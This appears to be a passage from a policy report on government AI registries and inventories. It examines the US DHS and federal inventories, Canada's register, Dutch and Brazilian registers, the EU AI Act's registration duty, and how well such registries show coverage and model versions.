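The best-documented use of a registry entry comes from the United States. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify that matches faces against government databases. The public learned of it in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. By November, civil-society groups were objecting to it in the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) from EPIC, a Washington privacy organisation, partly because ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specific to the app.

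DHS published its latest inventory on 28 January 2026. DHS AI Explorer's *AI Use Case Inventory* reproduces the entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, which lists the app as deployed and high-impact. The app was already notorious, so the entry did not reveal its existence, but it did identify NEC as the supplier of the technology. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, the supplier's identity had been an open question since the first reports. After reading the entry alongside others in the inventory, Biometric Update also concluded that the app collects data for a much larger identification system.

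The common form also made it easier to compare agencies. ICE and its sister agency Customs and Border Protection (CBP) each filed an entry for the same app. CBP reported sufficient monitoring protocols, while ICE reported that it was still developing its own and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. Reporters then compared the entries with the government's rules. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says* recounts that the White House issued its instructions on impact assessments before the deployment dates the agencies gave. These comparisons required no leaked documents, and the agencies could hardly dispute their own filings.

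FedScoop pointed out that agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses or stop them. The entry therefore identified a responsible agency, an unfinished duty and a deadline, which is close to what supporters of registries hope for. It is unclear whether ICE met the deadline or faced any consequence for missing it. According to a WIRED report of 5 February, summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app had been used in the field 100,000 times since its launch.

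Outside groups have also used the DHS inventories to track changes in how the department uses and classifies AI. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the department first classed 33 per cent of its 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights, then lowered the rating of several immigration tools and ended at about 20 per cent. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* compared successive lists and found almost 40 per cent more uses in January 2026 than in July 2025, with 24 new ones at ICE.

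The strongest support for the claim about unknown systems may be a less famous entry, the "Hurricane Score" that ICE uses in deciding whether to release people from detention and how closely to monitor them electronically. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that, according to the inventory, DHS does not notify the person or their lawyer of the score. A lawyer who reads the inventory at least knows to ask for the score. A court case in which a lawyer obtained it because of the entry would be much better evidence than download counts.

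### Whether records raise understanding and trust

GDS has tried to test whether ATRS records increase public trust, the benefit it cites most often. According to its roadmap for digital government, in March 2026 it "analysed published records" to determine how well they increase the public's understanding of, and trust in, government's use of algorithmic tools. The roadmap gives no sample, method or result, and GDS doesn't appear to have published them elsewhere.

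Even the short description is hard to evaluate fully. An analyst can read the records and judge whether they are clear and complete. But someone has to ask people whether the records change what they understand or how far they trust the government, preferably comparing those who have read a record with those who haven't.

The research behind the standard asked for the public's views before there were any records for them to read. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the research firm BritainThinks asked a diverse group of citizens which measures would do most for public understanding and trust. They wanted information that was easy to find and follow, including for people without an internet connection. The government also learned that the public might not look for this information, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*.

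A member of the ATRS team told Arriagada and Garrido that people like to know the information is there even if they don't want to read it, because they assume experts will read it and raise the alarm if something looks wrong. This explanation reconciles the two findings, but it implies that the public's trust is justified only if experts do read the information. At the time of the interview, the team had no way of knowing whether they did.

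## The case that central registries weaken or burden oversight

Researchers and civil-society groups fear that a government will publish a registry and then treat oversight as done. Companies and some public bodies complain that registration takes time, interferes with their own choices or exposes information that should stay secret. Researchers usually want fuller entries and companies want shorter ones, so a government that addresses one complaint tends to make the other worse.

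### Canada's register and the people around the software

The most detailed support for the researchers' worry comes from Das and colleagues, who analysed how Canada's government describes all 409 AI systems in its federal register. They did not test the systems.

They first counted the entries by main user, organisation, stage of development, supplier and use of personal data banks. Then they coded the written descriptions against ADMAPS, an existing framework for studying algorithms in public services. It covers the algorithm itself (including how uncertain its results are), the bureaucracy around it (including staff training) and the discretion of the people who use it. One author did the first round of coding, and all four then revised the codes together. Because the framework sets out what a full account of a system would cover, they could also treat what the entries left out as findings.

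Government employees are the intended users of 86.3 per cent of the systems in the register. The study's abstract describes these systems as "deployed internally for efficiency", which the figure does not fully support. Only 39 per cent of all systems in the register are in production, and 44 per cent are still in development. A tool for employees can also seriously affect people outside government. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search is a tool for officers that flags travellers and goods as high-risk.

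The entry for Fuzzy Search contains almost no information about how officers handle its flags. Officers might have to stop a flagged traveller, or they might be free to ignore the flag. A traveller who wants to complain needs to know which, because it determines whether the officer or the software in effect made the decision.

Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, even when the tool supports medical or security assessments. Many describe a tool as a pilot or a test, which at least warns the reader of uncertainty. Others stress accuracy and reliability. For example, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers says it can do so "when certain criteria are met", but doesn't mention blurred images or new kinds of fraud. Some entries mention no limits at all. Das and colleagues do not report how many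 entries fall into each group.

One study of a government AI register concludes that it presents AI as "reliable tooling" and hides the human judgment that makes the tools work. An officer has to notice and correct a system's mistakes, but the public record describes only the software. The study calls the result "visibility without contestability".

The paper acknowledges that it covers only what the register records, not undocumented systems or how officers actually work. A blank on training therefore does not show that staff are untrained. The paper also calls its coding interpretive and accepts that another framework would have highlighted other things in the same entries. It does not measure how often two coders would have agreed, which is accepted practice for this kind of analysis but leaves readers relying on the researchers' judgment.

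The best reply is that the register was a draft. The Treasury Board Secretariat, the office that sets administrative policy for Canada's federal government, released it as a "minimum viable product" and took comments until 31 March 2026. It had assembled the data from several sources, and Scassa describes the result as rough and "a conversation starter". None of the fields she lists covers training, error rates or human review, so some information is missing because the form has no place for it rather than because departments are hiding it. She suggests that the register also record whether a person oversees the system, and at what point.

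Das and colleagues would answer that they object to the choice of fields itself, and that such omissions are typical of registers everywhere. The second claim is too strong for a study of one register. The British template, for example, includes a question about what staff do with a tool's output. But Nayyar and colleagues found that governments seldom disclose human oversight, so Canada's omissions are common, though not inevitable.

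Canada's record on impact assessments, which are more demanding than short system descriptions, gives some reason for doubt. Since 2019 a federal directive has required agencies to complete an assessment for automated decision systems. Das and colleagues cite a count finding that only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Some of those tools may not have needed one. Still, short descriptions of 409 systems are much easier to find than the assessments that would let someone challenge a system.

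### What city registers could not show

Cath and Jansen compared the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki to security theatre, meaning visible measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Part of their argument was that the lists were short.

Critics pointed out that Amsterdam's register covered only systems the municipality itself ran. Its entry on cars that scan for parking offences omitted commercial scanning vehicles in the same streets, and its entry on the gait-recognition trial omitted the police's face-recognition trials at the same locations. Residents who read both entries could still be misled about who was monitoring them.

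Cath and Jansen also objected that a city that registers a system after building it has already skipped the question of whether to build it. Floridi had praised the registers, arguing that the possibility of someone watching would improve behaviour. Cath and Jansen replied that the watching falls to a small number of underfunded experts, campaigners and journalists, who were doing it before the registers existed and doubted that the registers would tell them enough.

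Some of this criticism is out of date. Brazil's courts must now register high-risk tools before development starts, and EU providers will have to register before they supply a system. Cath and Jansen also thought the most sensitive uses were unlikely to appear. The Dutch national register now contains 13 entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive policing, according to Scassa. Those entries are only about 1 per cent of the register, and Cath and Jansen were writing about city registers, but their prediction was too pessimistic.

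Cath and Jansen's point about boundaries still stands. A list of the systems public bodies run leaves out those that private companies run in the same place, however good its entries are. A registry also cannot settle whether a city should use AI for a given purpose. It can only give people information to argue about it, perhaps early enough to affect the decision. Cath and Jansen still called the registers a "laudable first step" and hoped the experiment would succeed.

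### A box-ticking exercise in the Netherlands

For *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, from the public organisations that create the registers and from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups meant to use them. She found that organisations disclose selectively and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs currently find the registers useful.

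This is the most direct evidence against registries so far. Nieuwenhuizen asked oversight bodies in a country with one of the largest registers in the world, whereas the interviewees who spoke well of registries to Arriagada and Garrido included no auditors. Twenty-seven interviews across two groups can't establish how widespread the opinion is, but a supporter of registries would have to explain why the people with the best reason to use the Dutch registers don't.

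The way organisations write the entries may partly explain this. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet divided the process into steps. They observed indifference at the documentation step and listed "gaming the system" under the review before publication, when staff rewrite the material for its audience. Staff who decide what the public reads about their own tool have an obvious reason to choose the harmless parts.

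Nieuwenhuizen still sees value in registers for the organisations that file, calling them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". She found signs that the duty to file may lead organisations to use algorithms more responsibly, even if no outsider reads the result. Supporters also argue that filling in the form improves the tools. If this effect is real, a registry could help oversight even if no overseer opened it, but the benefit would be hard to check because outsiders could not observe it.

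There is now fairly good evidence that registry entries leave out what overseers need, but the evidence that registries replace oversight is much weaker. Showing replacement would require a case in which an authority dropped an inspection because the system was already registered, or an agency refused to release documents because it had already published an entry. The closest examples are British ministers who answered parliamentary questions by pointing to the transparency standard. The American inventory had the opposite effect with ICE's face-recognition app, since reporters used the entries to ask harder questions.

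Das and colleagues warn against registers that become "endpoints rather than entry points". *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on municipal registers, similarly describes them as "transparency gateways". On this view, much of an entry's value depends on whether it leads to an assessment, a contract or an accountable official.

### The EU's argument over a €100 duty

The complaint about cost had its clearest test in the EU, over Article 49(2) of the AI Act. It requires providers to register Annex III systems that they have exempted from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3) as posing no significant risk. Registration lets others see who has claimed the exemption.

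On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete that requirement, as one of many changes meant to simplify the Act. In the accompanying working document, it called registration a burden "that is not justified because these AI systems do not pose significant risk" and noted that stakeholders had complained about it when asked for evidence. The German AI association KIBV (2026) had campaigned for the change and welcomed it.

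This does not seem to have been the main complaint. When the Commission asked companies that develop AI what obstacles they faced, they most often named missing standards and guidance (62 replies) and uncertainty about which rules applied to them (52).

The savings were also small. The Commission expected the whole proposal to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It estimated that this one duty required at most two and a half hours of work and €100 per company, because providers already have the information, according to a passage quoted in Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. At that rate, almost 30,000 companies would have to claim the exemption for the change to account for 1 per cent of the lower total. The Commission did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital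 and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package of digital reforms as overly simplistic and one-sided.

Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, published its letter with the signatures of 52 organisations and eight individuals, including La Quadrature du Net, which is challenging the French benefit scores in court, and Norway's equality ombud. The signatories argued that without registration, national authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued that companies would have an incentive to claim the exemption, and that those that accepted the full duties would lose business to those that didn't. People affected by a system would have no way to learn that its provider had opted out, and so could not challenge the decision. EDRi, a network of digital-rights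 groups, also signed the letter, and its *AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the change would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation.

The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), also advised against the deletion. They expected it to tempt providers into claiming exemptions "to avoid public scrutiny". In the same opinion, they supported the aim of easing administrative burdens, so their objection is harder to dismiss as a general dislike of deregulation.

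The Commission could reply that its proposal kept the duty to document a self-assessment before supplying a system, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms. But an authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows that the system exists. The Commission's main argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that these systems pose no significant risk. That is the judgment of the companies that sell them, and registration lets others question it.

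The rules had not yet begun to apply, so neither side could show how often companies would misuse the exemption. The signatories assumed that many would, while the Commission appeared to assume that none would. With so little evidence, a duty costing only €100 seems a worthwhile precaution.

The law that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026 keeps the registration duty but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system is not high-risk, or list the member states where they offer it. A recital calls the duty "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the provisional agreement to 7 May, the vote in Parliament to 16 June and the Council's adoption to 29 June.

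On the form, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, providers still give their details, the system's trade name, purpose and status, and the Article 6(3) condition they rely on. A reader will be able to see, for example, that a company claims its recruitment software does only preparatory work, but not why the company thinks so. Under the recital, national authorities can request the full assessment, but the public has no such right.

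Removing the country list saves the provider some fraction of two and a half hours, but it also undoes part of what the signatories wanted. Their example of 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another depends on knowing where each system is offered, which the entry will no longer show. An authority could sort entries by the provider's address, but that shows where the company is based, not where people encounter its product.

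The argument that registries are burdensome is stronger where the form is long. A British transparency record can take weeks to draft, which is a lot to ask for a minor tool. Das and colleagues want entries to cover training, discretion and uncertainty as well, and these additions would take longer to write than a trade name and a purpose. Scassa, who warns against overburdening the register with data points, sensibly suggests linking entries to existing assessments and audits, which would spare departments from writing everything twice.

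### The independence of Brazil's courts

Another objection is that the body running a registry may lack the authority to require entries. Brazil's constitution guarantees the judiciary administrative and financial autonomy, but it also gives the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) the power to oversee how courts run themselves. A court could argue that its autonomy covers its choice of software. This argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary supplies because many of the courts' tools help judges draft decisions. Resolution 615 also goes beyond record-keeping by discouraging a court from building a tool that another court already has.

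Registration doesn't tell a judge how to decide a case. Judges and council staff hold all the votes on the registry's committee, so the judiciary keeps its own record rather than reporting to the government of the day. This answers the objection to filing, but the pressure against building duplicate tools does limit a court's freedom. The limit is modest, and a council responsible for public money can defend it.

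Governments cannot easily protect local autonomy and also insist on a complete list. Most of the courts' AI projects were still missing from Sinapses at the end of 2025. This does not prove that the courts refused on principle, but the central body cannot compel them to file and has so far mostly failed to persuade them. The British government similarly left local councils free to ignore its standard.

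### Systems that officials would rather not describe

Some public bodies object that a full registry entry would defeat the purpose of the tool it describes. The Dutch consumer and competition regulator, the ACM, publishes its most important algorithms but describes some of them only in broad terms. A staff member told NL Digital Government, the Dutch government's site on digital policy, that giving more detail "could undermine our oversight." The worry is reasonable, because a company that knew which pattern triggers an investigation could avoid it and continue the offence.

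The ACM's case complicates both sides' arguments because the regulator uses algorithms to oversee companies, and others must oversee how it uses them. Broad wording protects its work on companies but weakens oversight of the regulator itself.

This objection justifies withholding some details, but seldom the existence of a system. Amsterdam's early register described a tool that estimates the likelihood that a resident is illegally renting out a home to tourists, and knowing that the tool exists doesn't tell anyone how to get past it. Scassa accepts that national security and cybersecurity systems may have to stay out of Canada's register. She is more doubtful about excluding law enforcement systems, because she thinks openness about predictive policing and face recognition serves the public interest, though some fraud detection tools may call for more caution. Judging by type of system,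 as she does, seems better than exempting a whole agency. A government can also show the sensitive part of an entry only to regulators, as the EU does, but then the public has to trust that a regulator is reading it.

### Where supporters and critics part

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that governments should keep some records. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about what a registry can achieve in practice, and six points matter most to someone in the French auditor's position.

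Supporters expect a firm duty to register to bring contentious systems onto the list, while critics expect those systems to stay off it. Das and colleagues give the example of Chinook, a tool used in processing Canadian visa applications, which does not appear under that name in the federal register. Supporters also count on an entry to identify the model and its origin. Critics can reply that the supplier may replace the underlying model while the trade name and statement of purpose in the entry stay the same.

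Requiring owners to keep registry entries up to date may not catch drift. Supporters rely on owners to report changes, but a model can get worse without anyone changing it, so the owner may have nothing to report. Supporters also expect savings when agencies reuse listed tools, but critics can answer that an agency may mistake a listing for a sign that the tool is safe for its own cases.

An investigator who finds a fault in one office needs to know every other office that runs the same model, and a registry that lists products or purposes may not contain that information. A registry's value also depends on the access it leads to. Supporters assume that an entry helps an overseer obtain the documents, the logs and the model, whereas critics suspect that the overseer will get only the entry.

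## Do registries list the systems that are in use?

If the French auditor looks up a benefits model in a registry and finds nothing, either the fund doesn't use such a model or it never registered the one it uses. How much the auditor can conclude from the missing entry depends on the registry's coverage, meaning the share of systems requiring registration that are actually registered. Anyone can count the entries, but it is much harder to find out how many systems should be registered, because nobody has a full list of what a government runs.

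Coverage also depends on which systems the rules require government bodies to list. A British department can leave out its invoice-sorting software and still comply, but an American agency that did the same would probably have an incomplete inventory.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If there is a second list of AI systems to compare with a registry, the overlap between the two can be used to estimate how many systems are in use. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

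Suppose a registry lists 50 systems and an independent survey finds 60, and 30 systems appear in both. The registry contains half of what the survey found. If the survey is a fair sample of everything in use, the registry should contain half of everything, so about 100 systems exist:

total ≈ (entries in the registry × systems in the survey) / systems in both = 50 × 60 / 30 = 100

Coverage is then 50 out of 100, or 50 per cent. This equals the share of the survey's systems that the registry lists, 30 out of 60.

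The estimate holds only if being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. With government AI it usually does, because a well-organised body with a conscientious data office both registers its tools and answers surveys. If another 60 systems belong to bodies that do neither, the formula still gives 100 because those systems appear on neither list, but the true total is 160 and the true coverage is 31 per cent. This error can't be detected from the two lists, and it always makes the registry look more complete than it is.

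A second list compiled from press reports could instead make a registry look worse than it is, because journalists and campaigners tend to find contentious systems, which may be the ones officials preferred not to register. Poor matching also lowers estimated coverage. If the analyst fails to recognise ten of the 30 shared systems because their names differ, the estimated total rises to 150 and coverage falls to 33 per cent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) could match only a little over 1,000 use cases by agency and name between the 2024 and 2025 US federal inventories, because some agencies don't give their entries lasting identifiers.

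### Brazil: about a third, probably less

Brazil comes closest to having a real second list. In late 2025 the courts' council, CNJ, sent the courts two forms, one about the court as a whole and one for each AI project. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) describes the first form, which was open from 6 to 18 November. The council approached 57 state, labour and federal courts, and 51 replied. IT staff completed 78 per cent of the replies, and the council relied on what respondents reported.

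About a third of the 157 known projects were in the Sinapses registry. According to CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, courts answered on the project form that they had registered 51, expected to register 42 soon, did not intend to register 21, and considered the platform incompatible or not applicable for 24. These answers add up to 138, and the council doesn't explain the other 19. The minutes of the supervising committee give the number registered as 55, which is also about a third.

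The formula is unlikely to give a reliable total from these numbers. CNJ lists the 55 among the results of the survey, so it may not be a separate count. If the 55 did come from the platform itself and included the 51, the formula would give about 169 projects in all (55 × 157 / 51), and the survey would have found nearly every one. Even then, the two lists would hardly be independent, since a court's IT department is likely to both register its tools and answer questions about them.

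The true share is therefore more likely to be below a third than above it. Nobody knows what the six courts that didn't respond use. The survey didn't cover the electoral and military courts, and it asked about projects, so it would miss a judge who drafts with a personal chatbot account. Some courts reported that their staff use such accounts, and 45 per cent had no formal guidance on personal use.

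Resolution 615 gave the courts until March 2026 to register existing projects, so they were not necessarily breaking the rules. Sixty-seven of the projects began in 2025, and CNJ doesn't say how many of those started before the resolution. If every court that promised to register had done so, 93 of the 157 projects (59 per cent) would have been in Sinapses.

The 45 projects whose courts did not intend to register them, or thought that Sinapses didn't apply, are a more serious problem, because extra time would not have got them registered. Some of these courts may have had a rented model and no file to deposit, which the redesigned platform should fix. A count on the new platform after the March deadline would be a much fairer test of the duty to register than the 2025 survey.

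### The UK: a rising count with no total

The British government began to make its transparency standard mandatory in March 2024, one group of departments at a time. Judging by figures in Data in Government, the standard's repository held only about six records that spring.

In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January. The count rose to 59 by May and reached 125 in April 2026.

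This is progress, but the count can't be used to work out what share of the systems in use are registered. It includes voluntary records from bodies outside the mandate, such as Camden Council's record of a tool for spotting tenants who are falling behind on rent. The mandatory records cover systems ranging from a tool that helps choose which vehicle-testing garages to inspect to the supercomputer behind the Met Office's weather forecasts. A doubling in the number of records is little evidence that the most contentious tools are among them.

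The Government Digital Service said that departments had published records for all the tools they had identified, but this cannot supply the missing total either. A tool that no department identified would be absent from both the records and the lists behind them, like the 60 invisible systems in the example above.

### The United States: two totals for one year

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has published two totals for the 2024 US inventory, 1,757 and 2,133. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) counted 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after submissions were due. By 23 January, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 from 41 agencies. The Justice Department (240), the Transportation Department (66), the Education Department (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16) account for the whole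 difference. The Justice Department classed 124 of its added uses as affecting people's rights or safety, so anyone who relied on the December figures missed more than a third of the entries in that class.

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases, which is 105 per cent more than the earlier 2024 total of 1,757 and 69 per cent more than the later 2024 total of 2,133. The later total is the better base, but Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* uses the earlier one. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the later total but still describes the number of use cases as more than doubling.

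Neither rate measures how fast agencies adopted AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. The agency had begun to report research uses it previously left out, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* notes that agencies have long been confused about which research uses belong in the list. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* explains that the department sometimes combines uses into one entry when several of its components use the same commercial tool for the same purpose. Both practices are legitimate, but each can change the total by far more than a real change in use would.

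### What the auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies for *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). The inventories listed about 1,200 uses. Five agencies had given complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and two of them included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories.

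In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO looked again at nine of the 15 and reported that all nine recommendations were still open. It found duplicate entries and empty fields in the data, but judged the lists good enough to give a general picture of how many uses agencies report. That standard seems right for a national total, but it doesn't help someone looking for a particular system.

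An auditor can't find the systems missing from a registry just by reading it. For *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), GAO read documents from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and interviewed the officials responsible for possible omissions. The IRS inventory lacked several tools that its criminal investigators use to gather online information for building cases. In earlier work, GAO had found that it also lacked the AI, including biometric technology, that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities.

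Officials gave ordinary explanations for the omissions. Those responsible for the ID.me contract didn't know the company was using AI. Investigators thought the rules on commercial tools were unclear, and said they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. The agency had thousands of contract documents that no one had searched for AI. It had stopped reviewing the quality of entries in early 2025, after staff cuts. Its governance team had also decided that a partial entry was better than none.

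An auditor can also check the tax agency's registry for gaps without a second list, because each entry's start date shows whether the system was already under way when an older list came out. IRS reported ten uses in August 2022. GAO found 43 others that had begun before then but didn't enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. On that count, the first list had fewer than one in five of the uses that the agency later recognised, although the rules would have let it withhold some of them. The delays continued. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool didn't enter the inventory until June 2025. This method also overstates how complete the registry is, because it misses systems that nobody has registered yet.

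A congressional auditor with access to an agency's internal inventory can also see AI uses that the public inventory leaves out. In December 2024, the IRS's internal inventory had 107 uses and its public one had 49. Most of the difference is lawful, since agencies are allowed to withhold sensitive uses and some research.

GAO's *Uses and Risks for Small Business Contracting and Innovation Research* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration, which lends to and supports small firms, had not consistently reported its AI uses. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and issued its first, with seven uses, in March 2026. Yet it had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans since 2021, and in 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses, according to FedScoop. Neither OMB total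 for 2024 includes any of these uses.

GAO's audits have had some effect. IRS began to add ID.me entries after GAO raised the matter, and IRS investigators planned to submit seven more uses. The agency's February 2026 policy explicitly covers contractors and law enforcement. IRS agreed with all eight new recommendations, which GAO listed as open pending the agency's formal response, due in autumn 2026. A House bill, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would require the Small Business Administration to carry out GAO's recommendations, although that agency already had a legal duty to publish.

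### Entries that changed around the deadline

A system can be listed and still escape the duties that listing is supposed to trigger. For example, American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact uses of AI or stop them. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their updated inventories with the earlier versions. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Energy Department relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records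 management system. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

Some of these changes look reasonable. An office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the rule requires agencies to retire tools that can't meet the safeguards. But when an agency gives no reason for a change, an outsider can't tell whether it is a correction or an evasion. EPA (2026) first posted its inventory on 10 February, and the spreadsheet on its page dates from 4 May, so comparing the labels requires a copy of the earlier file.

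The Department of Homeland Security published its revised AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard information, reclassified one screening tool as high-impact, and explained why it had downgraded a visa database. It gave no reasons for other changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers and deleted the safeguard information it had supplied. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, where most of the requirements don't apply, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The department also deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant for airport security's customer service staff.

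The "Hurricane Score" that ICE had used since 2019 appears in the July list as retired. This is much better than deleting the entry, because a lawyer with an older case can still learn that the score existed and when ICE began using it. The July list also shows a reporting delay. It gives June 2025 as the date ICE began using a translation tool for immigration interviews, but the January list had described that tool as not yet deployed.

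Downgrading began before the deadline. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety kept an equivalent label, and 32 lost it, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Eight others gained one. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a narrower test than the one it replaced. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI was part of a decision at all. Another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory are listed as systems that the rules presume to be high-impact but that agencies have decided are not.

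### Why public bodies register, or don't

A legal duty does not seem to be enough to fill a registry. The Small Business Administration ignored a statute for years, while British departments produced over a hundred records under a policy that Parliament never passed. The obvious difference is that a central team went through the British departments group by group, asking each for a list of its tools. The IRS also found more uses when its governance team sent requests to the whole agency, and it stopped checking entries when it lost staff. The comparison is rough because the British and American rules cover different things, but it suggests that a registration law will produce an incomplete registry unless the government also pays for staff to collect the entries.

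Of the schemes already operating, only the American one has a real sanction, and it applies only to uses that the agency has listed and labelled honestly. An agency that omits a tool or gives it a milder label avoids the deadline, at least until an auditor or a journalist notices. Correcting this incentive would require making it worse for an agency to be caught with an unlisted system than to list it.

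Tying money to registration might work better, because most bodies have to go through the finance office. In 2025 the US Treasury began to require the Secretary's approval for all new contracts, and officials could also require the inventory entry at a checkpoint like that. None of the four governments appears to have tied money to registration. Contracts could also provide a fairly independent second list for the two-list estimate, since officials write them for purchasing rather than transparency. GAO recommended that IRS find all its existing AI contracts, and an official who had tested keyword searches considered them feasible.

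Neither approach would catch everything. Contracts often describe the result an agency wants without mentioning AI. They also don't cover tools that a public body builds itself, and Brazilian courts developed 99 of the 157 projects there without an outside partner. Nor is there a contract when staff use a free chatbot.

A registry's definition of AI can exclude systems even when no one is trying to hide them. American agencies had to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. Under those rules, CNAF's scoring tool, a logistic regression, would have been listed in 2023 but could have been left out in 2024 while it was still selecting households for checks. The British standard avoids this because its scope is wider, but officials still decide whether a tool's influence is significant enough to record. Where a body decides for itself whether a system requires extra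 work, it will classify some borderline systems as not requiring it.

### A ban on using unregistered systems

The EU's AI Act is more direct, as Article 26(8) bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. An authority can hardly avoid checking the database, because it needs the provider's entry to complete its own. Companies that want to sell to governments therefore have a commercial reason to register, and their customers do some of the following up that a central team would otherwise do.

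This should help most with purchased systems. When an authority builds its own, as CNAF did, there is no second party to notice a missing entry. The ban also applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether will not register it. The authority must then decide whether the provider is right, and has little reason to disagree if it is eager to use the product.

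Enforcement will also vary, because the Act lets each member state decide how far it can fine its own public authorities. The ban takes effect in December 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it works. National authorities could test it soon afterwards by sampling public contracts for Annex III purposes, such as assessing benefit claims or sorting job applicants, and counting how many of the systems are in the database.

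## Can a registry show which model is running and where it came from?

If the French auditor does find an entry for the benefits model, the entry is useful only if it lets the auditor trace the claimant's file to the model that scored it. A reasonable test for any registry is therefore whether an outsider who knows a decision and its date can use the registry to find out which model and version the public body used, who supplied it, what other model it was built on, and what data its makers trained it on.

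The hard part is showing which version was running on a given date. Suppose an agency replaces version 1 of a tool with version 2 on 1 March but doesn't correct its registry entry until 1 June. Someone who looks in July will see version 2 and may assume that it handled a case in February. A copy of the page saved in April will list version 1, which is wrong even for a case decided that month. To be right every time, a registry would have to record the date each version went into service, because the date an official edited the page is a poor substitute.

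### The version on the day of the decision

None of the four registries' rules requires public bodies to record that day, but Brazil's come closest. The list on the main screen of a court's electronic case system covers only the present, but CNJ's *Resolução nº 615* (2025) also requires the court's internal system to automatically record any use of generative AI by a judge to draft a decision, even if the judge doesn't mention it in the text.

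A Brazilian court should therefore be able to establish that AI had a part in a particular decision. But the resolution doesn't require the automatic record to include the model's version. To find the version, an inspector would still need an old copy of the list, which could be up to twelve months out of date if the court considered the changes since the last update insignificant.

The UK offers the best public trail. Its template has a field for each model's name and version, and according to the guidance in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the government's website will archive earlier, dated versions of each record. An outsider examining a decision made last autumn could look for the record that was public at the time. Its accuracy would depend on how promptly the department had reported changes, since the guidance only recommends that teams review their records every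 few months. Each record also carries the version number of the standard itself, which identifies the form officials filled in, not the tool.

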